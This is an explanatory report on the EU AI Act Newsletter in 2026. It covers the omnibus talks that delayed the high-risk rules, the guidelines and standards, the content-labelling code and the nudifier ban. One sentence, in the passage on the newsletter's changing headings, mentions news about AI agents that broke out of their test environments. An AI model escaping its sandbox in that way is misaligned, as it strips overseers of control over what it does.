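# The EU AI Act Newsletter in 2026: the omnibus talks and the high-risk deadlines

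## The newsletter and the state of the AI Act in January 2026

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a digest of news and commentary about the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Risto Uuk writes it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, publishes it on Substack about every two weeks. The first issue of 2026, #93, appeared on 5 January, and #115 appeared on 24 November. Most of the Act was due to start applying in August 2026. Nine days before the deadline, EU lawmakers postponed a large part of it, the rules for "high-risk" systems.

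### How an issue comes together

*The EU AI Act Newsletter* comes out roughly every two weeks, though the gap was almost three weeks before #97 in March and three weeks before #114 in November. Issues are short, and the narrated versions Uuk offers run for eight to ten minutes. Each issue opens with a few items of official news, followed by "Analyses", a section of one-paragraph summaries of what other people have written. Some issues end with job adverts or a list of tools.

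Issue #93 is a fair specimen, if a thin one after the holidays. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #93* has a single official item, on the first draft of a voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content. Five summaries follow:

- a *Nature* editorial that calls for AI laws in every country
- a report by Maximilian Henning of the Brussels news site Euractiv, on a proposed common icon for deepfakes
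- a piece from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on Europe's preparations for the Act
- a guide to assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, from the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights
- a law firm's note on what the Act means for carmakers

Uuk seems to add almost nothing of his own, and he marks nothing as his own. The summary of the *Nature* editorial ends "Let 2026 be the year we reach consensus on this", and a reader can't tell from the page whether this hope comes from the editorial or from Uuk.

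Only one of the six items in #93 comes from the specialist press. In other issues the share is much higher, and even the official news at the top draws on press stories. Uuk took both of the opening items visible in #89 from Luca Bertuzzi of MLex, a subscription service for regulatory news. He led #94 with a story by Pieter Haeck of POLITICO, and #95 and #96 with stories by Henning. In #101, he again relied on Haeck and Henning for his account of the collapse of talks between the EU's institutions in the spring. Both news items in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) are POLITICO stories.

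This matters because lawmakers settle EU laws largely in private, and a reporter with a leaked draft is often the only source. It also makes the newsletter hard to check. MLex and POLITICO's professional service limit their articles to subscribers, so many readers will see Uuk's paragraph but not the article it is based on.

Then there is the matter of interests. FLI lobbies on the law that its newsletter covers. The newsletter's own description of FLI includes the organisation's number in the EU transparency register, the public list of groups that try to influence EU policy. In his staff profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*, FLI states that he is its head of European policy and research and that he helped to shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. (The profile also gives the newsletter more than 50,000 subscribers.)

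The newsletter sometimes carries in-house commentary as well. Uuk wrote the headline argument in issue #78 of *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, from May 2025, with Sten Tamkivi, an Estonian investor. In #112, on 6 October 2026, Uuk summarised a German lawmaker's complaint that Brussels had neglected the question of who pays when AI causes harm. Twelve days later he spoke for FLI on a podcast about that debate, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Anyone can check his official items against the Commission's website, but his choice of which analyses to pass on is harder to audit, and a lobbyist's preferences would most likely show there.

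Uuk marked the 100th issue, on 20 April 2026, with an open question session in the Substack chat. By October the newsletter had added an interview podcast to its narrated issues, and the masthead read "The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast". The first heading was still "Legislative Process" in #110, sent on 8 September, but was "Developments" in #111 two weeks later. The new heading fits better, because by then the amendment to the Act was law and the news was mostly about enforcement and about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments.

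### What the Act asks, and of whom

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them only if they manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that a human can oversee the system. A third tier carries only transparency duties, set out in Article 50. People must be told that they are talking to a machine, synthetic content must carry a machine-readable mark, and deepfakes must be labelled. Everything else, such as spam filters, is largely free of specific duties.

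A system can be high-risk in two ways, and the difference matters in all the arguments of 2026. An *Annex III system* is a standalone system that is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education, access to essential services or policing. An *Annex I system* is high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device.

Makers of products in Section A of Annex I, such as machinery, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to write those requirements into each sector's own rules. A company whose system falls under Annex III may conclude that it does only narrow or preparatory work and so isn't high-risk, but the company has to document its reasoning.

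The *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, has most of the duties. The *deployer* uses the system professionally. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. Deployers have lighter duties, but some, particularly public bodies, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. National market surveillance authorities check the systems on sale and can impose penalties.

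*General-purpose AI (GPAI) models*, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, have separate rules. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties because failures of these models could cause harm across the EU, which the Act calls systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models.

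Much of this is too general to follow as it stands. The Act demands, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy from a high-risk system, and an engineer can't test for "appropriate". Three kinds of document are meant to fill the gap:

- **Guidelines** give the Commission's reading of the law. They don't bind the courts, but they show companies how the Commission understands a rule. The most awaited were the Article 6 guidelines, on which systems count as high-risk. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, from a law firm, gives their due date as 2 February 2026.
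- **Harmonised standards** are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it enjoys a presumption of compliance, and it's up to an authority to show otherwise. If standards fail to arrive, the Commission can issue "common specifications" to the same effect.
- **Codes of practice** are voluntary. Companies, academics and civil society groups help to draft them under the AI Office's guidance, and a company that signs one commits itself to a particular way of meeting its duties. The code for GPAI models came out in July 2025.

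Of the three, a missing standard does the most damage. Some product laws let manufacturers certify their own products instead of using an outside assessment body. If a product contains high-risk AI, however, its manufacturer can do this only if it has applied standards (or common specifications) that cover all the Act's requirements. Without standards, it must use an assessment body, and the member states were late in designating those too.

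### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages. Article 113 sets the dates, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces its original wording. *Application of the AI Act*, by the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, lists the duties by date.

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") |
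| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models; national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything not listed elsewhere, including Annex III systems and the Article 50 transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Annex I systems |

Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general date and treats the other dates as exceptions. The duties for Annex III systems would therefore start automatically that day unless Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the law first. GPAI providers had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them, because Article 101, which gives it that power, also did not apply until August 2026.

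Issue #93 gives these dates unchanged in its note on carmakers, with high-risk duties beginning in August 2026 and the product rules a year later. This was correct, since the dates were still law. But a new reader would not learn from the issue that seven weeks before its publication, the Commission had asked to move both dates. Uuk had covered the request in #91.

### From "no stop the clock" to a conditional start

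In Brussels, "stop the clock" means postponing the dates in an existing law. In the summer of 2025, a number of companies and several governments wanted to do this with the AI Act. On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press conference that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, and pointed to the deadlines in the legal text, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Four days later, Uuk put the words under the title of #81, "Pause the AI Act?". The issue drew 163 likes, while none of the next eleven got more than 24.

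By autumn the refusal had narrowed. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* that a Commission official told members of the European Parliament on 22 September that there would be no "overall" moratorium, wording that left a partial one possible. The Commission was already collecting views for a "digital omnibus", a single package of amendments to several digital laws.

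Denmark held the Council's rotating presidency, and on 10 October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause in an interview for Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. She argued that companies can't comply with requirements when the standards and guidelines that explain them don't exist. Germany's digital ministry drafted a paper that suggested delaying the high-risk rules by a year. MLex's *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause* reported that more governments favoured a delay than before, but that Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Latvia were against it. On 17 November, in #90, Uuk told readers to expect a proposal for a year's delay.

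The proposal came two days later and went further than a year. In the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the reasons are close to the Danish minister's. Standards were late, guidance was missing, and member states had been slow to name their authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission did not simply pick a new date, though. It proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the missing support, in this order:

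1. The Commission judges that enough support is available, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines.
2. It confirms this in a formal decision.
3. The duties start after a transition period, six months later for Annex III systems and twelve months later for Annex I systems.
4. If no decision comes, or it comes too late, the duties start anyway on a backstop date: 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

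If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that the standards for Annex III systems were ready, providers would have had to comply six months later, from 1 April 2027. If the confirmation had come in September 2027, the six months would have run into March 2028, so the December 2027 backstop would have applied instead.

Sixteen months was therefore the longest possible delay for Annex III systems, and the Commission wrote "up to 16 months" in its announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). Uuk kept the "up to" in #91. *EU Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, omitted it and presented December 2027 as the new start date. This misread the proposal, but the date turned out to be right because lawmakers later kept the two backstop dates and removed the condition.

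The condition was attractive because no company would face a duty before it had the means to meet it. But a provider of hiring software might have learned its real deadline only six months ahead, and the Commission would have decided when those six months began, even though its own guidelines were part of the missing support.

The Commission also wanted to turn companies' AI literacy duty into a task for itself and the member states, and to stop requiring registration of Annex III systems that use the exit described above. The AI Office would supervise systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, along with AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 extra full-time posts. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market would get six more months to add machine-readable marks. The bans and the GPAI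 duties stayed in place, so the promise of no overall moratorium held, but it's harder to say the same of Regnier's promise of "no pause".

The Commission called the amendments technical and did not carry out an impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept, because a fixed delay was one such option and the German ministry had just set it out in writing. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because neither the list of regulated systems nor the requirements would change. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* likewise describes the risk tiers and the substance of the duties as unchanged. But if the duties begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm in early 2027 will have fewer protections.

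In January 2026 all this was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council had until 2 August to agree on a text and publish it. If they missed that date, the duties for Annex III systems would begin on the original schedule, whether or not the standards were ready.

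## The omnibus negotiations, January to July 2026

The first big addition to the Commission's proposal concerned "nudifier" apps rather than deadlines. At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the AI model on the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs. By 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, had urged the Commission to ban such apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Uuk covered the call in #94.

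The Commission already considered the conduct illegal and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it wasn't obvious that the AI Act needed a ban too. Parliament's lead negotiators left a ban out of their first draft, as Digital Watch reported in *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. But platform law mostly deals with images once they are circulating, while a product ban can keep the tool off the market. Belgium later gave this advance protection as its reason for making the ban a condition of its support.

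In comments on a Council draft from late February, Finland objected to new prohibitions, warning that they would complicate the talks and push adoption closer to August. The talks did run late, but over a different issue.

The Council was also rewriting the part on the AI Office, and in #96 Uuk reported on drafts covering the Office's inspection powers. Under the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also fine companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

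These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, as well as Grok as part of X. A small recruitment firm that builds a tool on OpenAI's model answers to its national authority. National authorities also keep oversight of several sensitive areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts, even where the model and system come from the same company. Lawmakers promised the Office "adequate resources" but named no figure, leaving the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

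### Why the condition disappeared

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 13 March. Parliament's two lead committees approved Parliament's position on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The first trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, took place the same day, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

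Parliament and the Council did not need to negotiate the dates, because both had removed the Commission's condition that standards or other support be ready first and kept its two backstop dates. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* lists predictability and legal certainty as Parliament's stated reasons. The Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* records the same change.

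Business groups had disagreed about when the high-risk rules should start. Maria Niestadt collected their positions in a March 2026 briefing for Parliament's research service. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the arrival of standards and guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted it to come a full year after the standards. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for the two fixed dates that became law.

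The fixed date turned the Commission's proposed delay of "up to 16 months" into one of exactly 16 months. It lets companies plan their budgets and hiring, and it removes the Commission's power to trigger the duties. But companies lose the assurance that support would come before the duties, which the backstops had already limited, and the public loses the chance of an early start.

### Machinery, medical devices and the failed trilogue

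The talks broke down on 28 April over Annex I, the list of product laws. Parliament wanted to move every product from Section A, where the Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B, where they apply through each sector's own rules.

Parliament's amendment deletes Section A and moves all twelve product groups to Section B, including machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. It appears in the negotiators' working document, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets the rival texts side by side. Few people would have guessed the extent of the change from Parliament's press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which says that obligations "can be less stringent" for products under sectoral law. Uuk repeated that line in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU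 AI Act Newsletter #99*. Further down, the issue hinted at the change in a summary of advice from the AI Standards Lab, which preferred the Council's approach to "Parliament's exclusions".

For diagnostic devices such as blood tests, Parliament's text treated the Act's requirements as part of the sector's own safety rules and barred the Commission from going beyond them. The amendment would not simply have freed the products it covered from those requirements, so the dispute was largely about which law manufacturers must follow, who checks their products, and how much the EU can vary the rules between sectors.

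According to reports Uuk summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the centre-right in Parliament pushed for the change with Germany's backing. The centre-left and several member states opposed it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. His coalition partner, the Social Democrats, disagreed. The day before the trilogue, their group in the German parliament sent its colleagues in Brussels a letter headed "VERY URGENT!". They argued that separate regimes would produce inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and would suit foreign companies better than European ones.

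The centre-left's position is odd. Only 68 members had voted against Parliament's text or abstained in March, so much of the centre-left must have voted for a package that contained this amendment. Michael McNamara, the liberal who led for the civil liberties committee, had called the package a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". Many on the centre-left probably accepted the amendment to secure a common position and expected the Council to resist it.

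In a joint statement of 12 March, several business organisations warned of overlapping and possibly conflicting duties, and asked lawmakers to regulate AI through the product laws that the organisations' members already followed. This is a fair worry for a maker of surgical robots that keeps one set of safety files for the device and another for its software. But the Act already allowed manufacturers to combine its risk and quality checks with the ones they do anyway. They lacked guidance on how to do this, and that could be fixed without removing twelve kinds of product from the Act's direct reach.

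The negotiators ended their 28 April meeting without setting a date for the next one. They had three months left, and a deal still needed votes in both institutions, legal checks and publication.

### The deal of 7 May

Negotiators met again the following week for the third trilogue and reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Only machinery moved to Section B, and the other eleven product groups stayed where they were. By a simple count, that is a clear win for the Council, though machinery matters a great deal to German industry.

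The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stayed in Section A, lawmakers allowed the Commission to limit a particular duty under the Act if the sector's law already gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must publish guidance on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027 and identify the duties it can limit by 2 August 2027.

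The Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about this timetable in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It argued that a single deadline could turn a tool for handling overlaps as they appear into a one-time exercise, and that guidance written a year before the duties apply might not be reliable. The first objection is stronger, because sectoral rules will keep changing after August 2027. The second is harder to accept, because manufacturers need time to use the guidance and the Commission's own late guidance was one of the reasons for the omnibus.

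The issue of medical devices may also come up again. The Commission has separately proposed revising the medical device laws, and it stated that the omnibus deal does not affect that proposal. The Standing Committee of European Doctors had already warned that such a revision could stop the Act's high-risk safeguards from applying to those devices.

Lawmakers also narrowed the product category by redefining "safety component". An AI system in a product no longer counts as one if it only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The manufacturer determines the system's intended purpose, so the effect of the change will depend largely on how market surveillance authorities treat that exception.

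### Adoption and the new dates

The remaining steps were quick by EU standards. The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, and Uuk reported it a week later in #102, with both new dates correct. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had dropped by 146 votes since March, with nearly all of the loss going to abstentions. The totals alone don't show whether the unhappy members thought the deal did too much for industry or too little.

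In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the two lead negotiators described the law differently. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara spoke of extending "certain timelines" while keeping the Act's architecture. McNamara's account is closer to the text, since the existing bans, the GPAI duties and most of the Article 50 duties kept their dates.

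The Council adopted the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and health ministers in Luxembourg. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains two mistakes. It says providers of existing generative AI systems get three extra months to mark their output, but the law gives them four. It also says the Commission will remove overlaps through "implementing acts", but the law requires delegated acts, which, unlike implementing acts, either Parliament or the Council can veto.

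The presidents of the two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| | Annex III systems (standalone) | Annex I systems (in products) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 6 months after the Commission confirms support; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after the Commission confirms support; 2 August 2028 at the latest |
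| Council position, 13 March 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Parliament position, 26 March 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original Act, a firm that sells a program for screening CVs, for example, would have had to comply by 2 August 2026, because hiring is on the Annex III list. It now has until 2 December 2027.

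In practice, the firm may have much longer to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that having one unit on the market by then is enough to qualify. If the firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Software rarely stays unchanged for years, so the exemption may often be short-lived, but a firm could also hold back improvements to keep it. The original Act had this exemption too, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify.

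A lift, for example, might have two AI components. One stops the doors from closing on a passenger. It prevents injury, so it is a safety component. If lift law requires an outside assessment of the lift, the high-risk rules apply to this component from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The other component predicts where people will be waiting and sends the cars there. If it fails, people wait longer, so it isn't a safety component.

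If Parliament's position had prevailed, the door component would have come under lift law alone. An industrial press is machinery, so the manufacturer of a press with a similar safety component will follow the Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements that the Commission still has to write.

### The ban and the other changes

The Regulation sets 2 December 2026 as the start date for the ban on sexual deepfake tools, two months earlier than the Council wanted. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Providers may not market a tool made for this purpose. They also may not market a general image generator if people can reliably make such pictures with it without much technical effort and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. This second rule would cover a general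 assistant like Grok.

Professional users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions or abuse material that police generate in an investigation. Governments agreed the police exemption at the last minute in March, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). The law leaves fairly open what counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard. Its recitals, the explanatory part, refer to the state of the art and mention refusal training, output filters and ways to report abuse.

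On several other points, lawmakers pulled the Commission's proposal back towards the original Act:

- A company that decides its Annex III system isn't high-risk must still register it in the EU database, though with less information. The Commission had wanted to drop this duty. Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities objected.
- Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.
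- Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends this to deployers and to other AI systems, but keeps the test of strict necessity. The CV firm may use such data only if synthetic or anonymised data won't do the job, and must delete it afterwards.

Companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business now get some of the same relief, such as simpler documentation and lower caps on fines. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. The Council had asked for four more months. The AI Office may also run its own sandbox for the systems it supervises.

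### Arguments over the delay

The best argument for the delay is that companies could not have shown they complied. Lawmakers gave much the same reasons in the Regulation as the Commission had in its proposal. A large company might have paid lawyers and consultants to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, but a small one would have had to guess or keep its product off the market.

The cost argument for the delay is weaker. According to Niestadt's briefing, the Commission estimated that the new high-risk timeline would save between €68 million and €204 million, which is not much across the whole EU economy. The Commission expected the whole omnibus to save up to €429.5 million a year, but more than half of that was to come from ending companies' AI literacy duty, and lawmakers kept a softer version of it. The Commission did no impact assessment, so there is no matching estimate of the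 delay's harm to the people the rules protect.

Amnesty International, in an analysis that Uuk summarised in #99, called the Commission's digital omnibus proposals an unprecedented rollback of digital protections. It blamed lobbying by large technology companies and particularly criticised the delay and the exemption for systems already on the market. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also objected to the delay. Before the Commission published the proposals, a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions demanded that it stop any attempt to reopen the Act.

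"Rollback" describes the proposal better than the final law, which kept registration and strict necessity and added a new ban. The story about big technology companies is also incomplete, because their GPAI duties were not delayed and the fiercest fight was over factory machines and medical devices. But Amnesty has a strong case on the exemption. Missing standards are a reason to delay enforcement, but not a reason to keep exempting a hiring tool after the standards arrive because it went on sale during the delay.

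Many in industry wanted more than they got. The Commission had offered six extra months to mark AI-generated content. CCIA Europe asked for twelve, but lawmakers cut the period to four. In a joint statement on 13 April, the software association BSA and other groups welcomed the fixed dates and called for a "highly ambitious text".

Lawmakers wrote in a recital that the Commission should have the support measures ready "in due time", but the dates are now fixed, so the duties will start even if the measures are late. If the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, the firm with the CV program will again be a few months from a legal deadline without an agreed way to meet it, as it was in the spring of 2026.

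## Guidelines, standards and the content-labelling code

The first support measure due in 2026 was the Commission's guidelines on Article 6, which were to come with a comprehensive list of practical examples. The Commission missed the 2 February deadline. Issue #95 of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) cited a Euractiv report in which a Commission spokesperson said that officials had received substantial feedback over the previous month and were still incorporating it.

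This explanation is weak. The Commission had already gathered views the previous summer, and if one month of comments could upset the schedule, it was too tight. The Commission was also asking lawmakers to postpone the rules that the guidelines explain, which can't have made the work more urgent. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the parliamentary group that monitors enforcement of the Act, called the delay "entirely unacceptable" and said it undermined the AI Office's credibility.

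The spokesperson promised a draft for consultation before the end of February, but the Commission missed that date as well. The draft came out on 19 May, twelve days after negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules.

### Sorting high-risk systems from the rest

The draft interprets Article 6 of the Act, which contains both routes into the high-risk category. For standalone systems, a use on the Annex III list doesn't settle the matter, and the provider has two more questions to answer:

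1. Does the system profile people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data? If so, it is always high-risk.
2. If it doesn't profile anyone, does it do only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human's assessment, without significant risk to people? If so, the provider may treat it as not high-risk.

The program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, because ranking people means evaluating them. A program that only copies CVs with different layouts into one standard form is also used in hiring, but it performs a narrow procedural task without evaluating anyone, so its provider can use the exemption in the last step. Companies need worked examples for the harder cases between these two, such as a program that highlights the parts of a CV that match the job advert. Highlighting could count as preparation, but it also starts to evaluate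 the applicant.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* gives 23 June as the consultation's closing date, while other accounts give 23 July. An extension may explain the difference. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.

### The standards so far

CEN and CENELEC write the standards for high-risk systems through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Its members come from industry, research and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft the standards. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten subjects, listed in its *General FAQ*, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

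The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. One difficulty was that they couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within a company. The Commission found that its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires.

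In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) and covered by Uuk in #89. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go to the working groups for final comments and then to a public enquiry, where the national standards bodies and other interested parties can respond. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

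When the vote is skipped, the committee leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, so a company could build its product to a first edition with faults the experts already know about. CEN and CENELEC insist that the process remains open. On 27 November 2026, however, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her investigation also covered how inclusive the process is.

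So far the work has produced one standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, EN 18286 on quality management, which was ready in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said it "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. This was premature, because the Commission did not cite it in the Official Journal until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

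The other main drafts appear in a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). On 21 October, ten weeks before the target ran out, Parliament's researchers reported that the remaining standards were still in development. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

| Subject | Document | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; cited in the Official Journal |
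| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

EN 18286 covers how a provider assigns responsibilities, controls changes and documents its work. The firm with the CV program can now set up its procedures with some confidence, but it still has no agreed way to show that the program is accurate enough or that it treats men and women alike. The European drafts on accuracy on the Luxembourg list cover only computer vision, though an international draft on measuring classification and recommendation systems may help.

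EN 18286, the only finished standard, gives a rough idea of how long the process takes. In late October 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected to open its enquiry within weeks. The standard was adopted in July 2026 and cited in October, so the process took about eleven months. At that pace, a draft has to enter its enquiry by around the start of 2027 to be of legal use by 2 December 2027, and companies would then get it just as the duties begin.

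### Three versions of the labelling code

Work on the code for labelling AI-generated content went much faster. Independent experts began drafting it in November 2025 and finished in June 2026. One section covers providers' duty to mark synthetic content, and the other covers deployers' duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

The first draft, of 17 December 2025, drew on 187 written submissions and three workshops. Providers would make their marks machine-readable, detectable and interoperable, and those that train their own models would help other companies build systems whose output people can identify. For deepfakes, the drafters proposed a common EU icon built around a two-letter abbreviation ("AI" in English). Signatories would use the letters alone until the icon was ready. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI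 Generated Content* describes a draft in which deployers would also distinguish "fully AI-generated" content from "AI-assisted" content, such as an AI summary of a human's text.

The second draft of the content-labelling code followed on 5 March 2026. According to issue #97 of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), the drafters streamlined the text to reduce the burden on companies. They gave providers more flexibility in marking and detection, promoted open standards, took a more practical approach to deployers' labels and kept the plan for an EU icon.

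The Commission published the final text of the code on 10 June. Signatories must mark content in more than one layer, and Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) mentions digitally signed metadata as one of them. Metadata is attached to a file and is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying but may not survive heavy editing. With both layers, a picture that has lost one mark may still carry the other. Providers must also make detection possible, at least for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

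The single icon has become a set of icons, which deployers "may" use, according to the European Commission. Disclosure is still mandatory, but people may see several kinds of label instead of the one they were originally meant to recognise at a glance.

The deployer's duty to label text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can publish an AI-drafted article about an election without a label if an editor has properly checked it, but a town council that posts AI-written flood advice without reading it must label it.

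Companies that sign the code can cite it anywhere in the EU because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. A company that chooses its own method must show that it is adequate, and each national authority will judge that for itself.

On 31 July the Commission said the code had more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). By 18 November the Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers. The total slightly overstates the code's support because seven Balkan offices of the advertising agency McCann are counted separately. More importantly, neither xAI, whose Grok caused the scandal in January, nor the image generator Midjourney is on the list, though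 Article 50 still binds both.

### The guidelines on Article 50 and the grace period

The Commission also had to explain who falls under Article 50. It published guidelines on this on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. According to the covering document, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Commission had approved only the content. It would formally adopt the guidelines once all the translations were ready, and they would not apply until then, although law firms described them as final.

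For some time after 2 August, therefore, companies had binding duties, but the guidance had no formal status. This probably made little practical difference, because nobody expected the wording to change. The European Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted. By 5 November it offered them in every official EU language except Romanian.

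Lawmakers had meanwhile given more time to providers whose image generators were on the market before 2 August 2026. These providers had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, while providers of newer generators had to mark pictures from launch. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to comply at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

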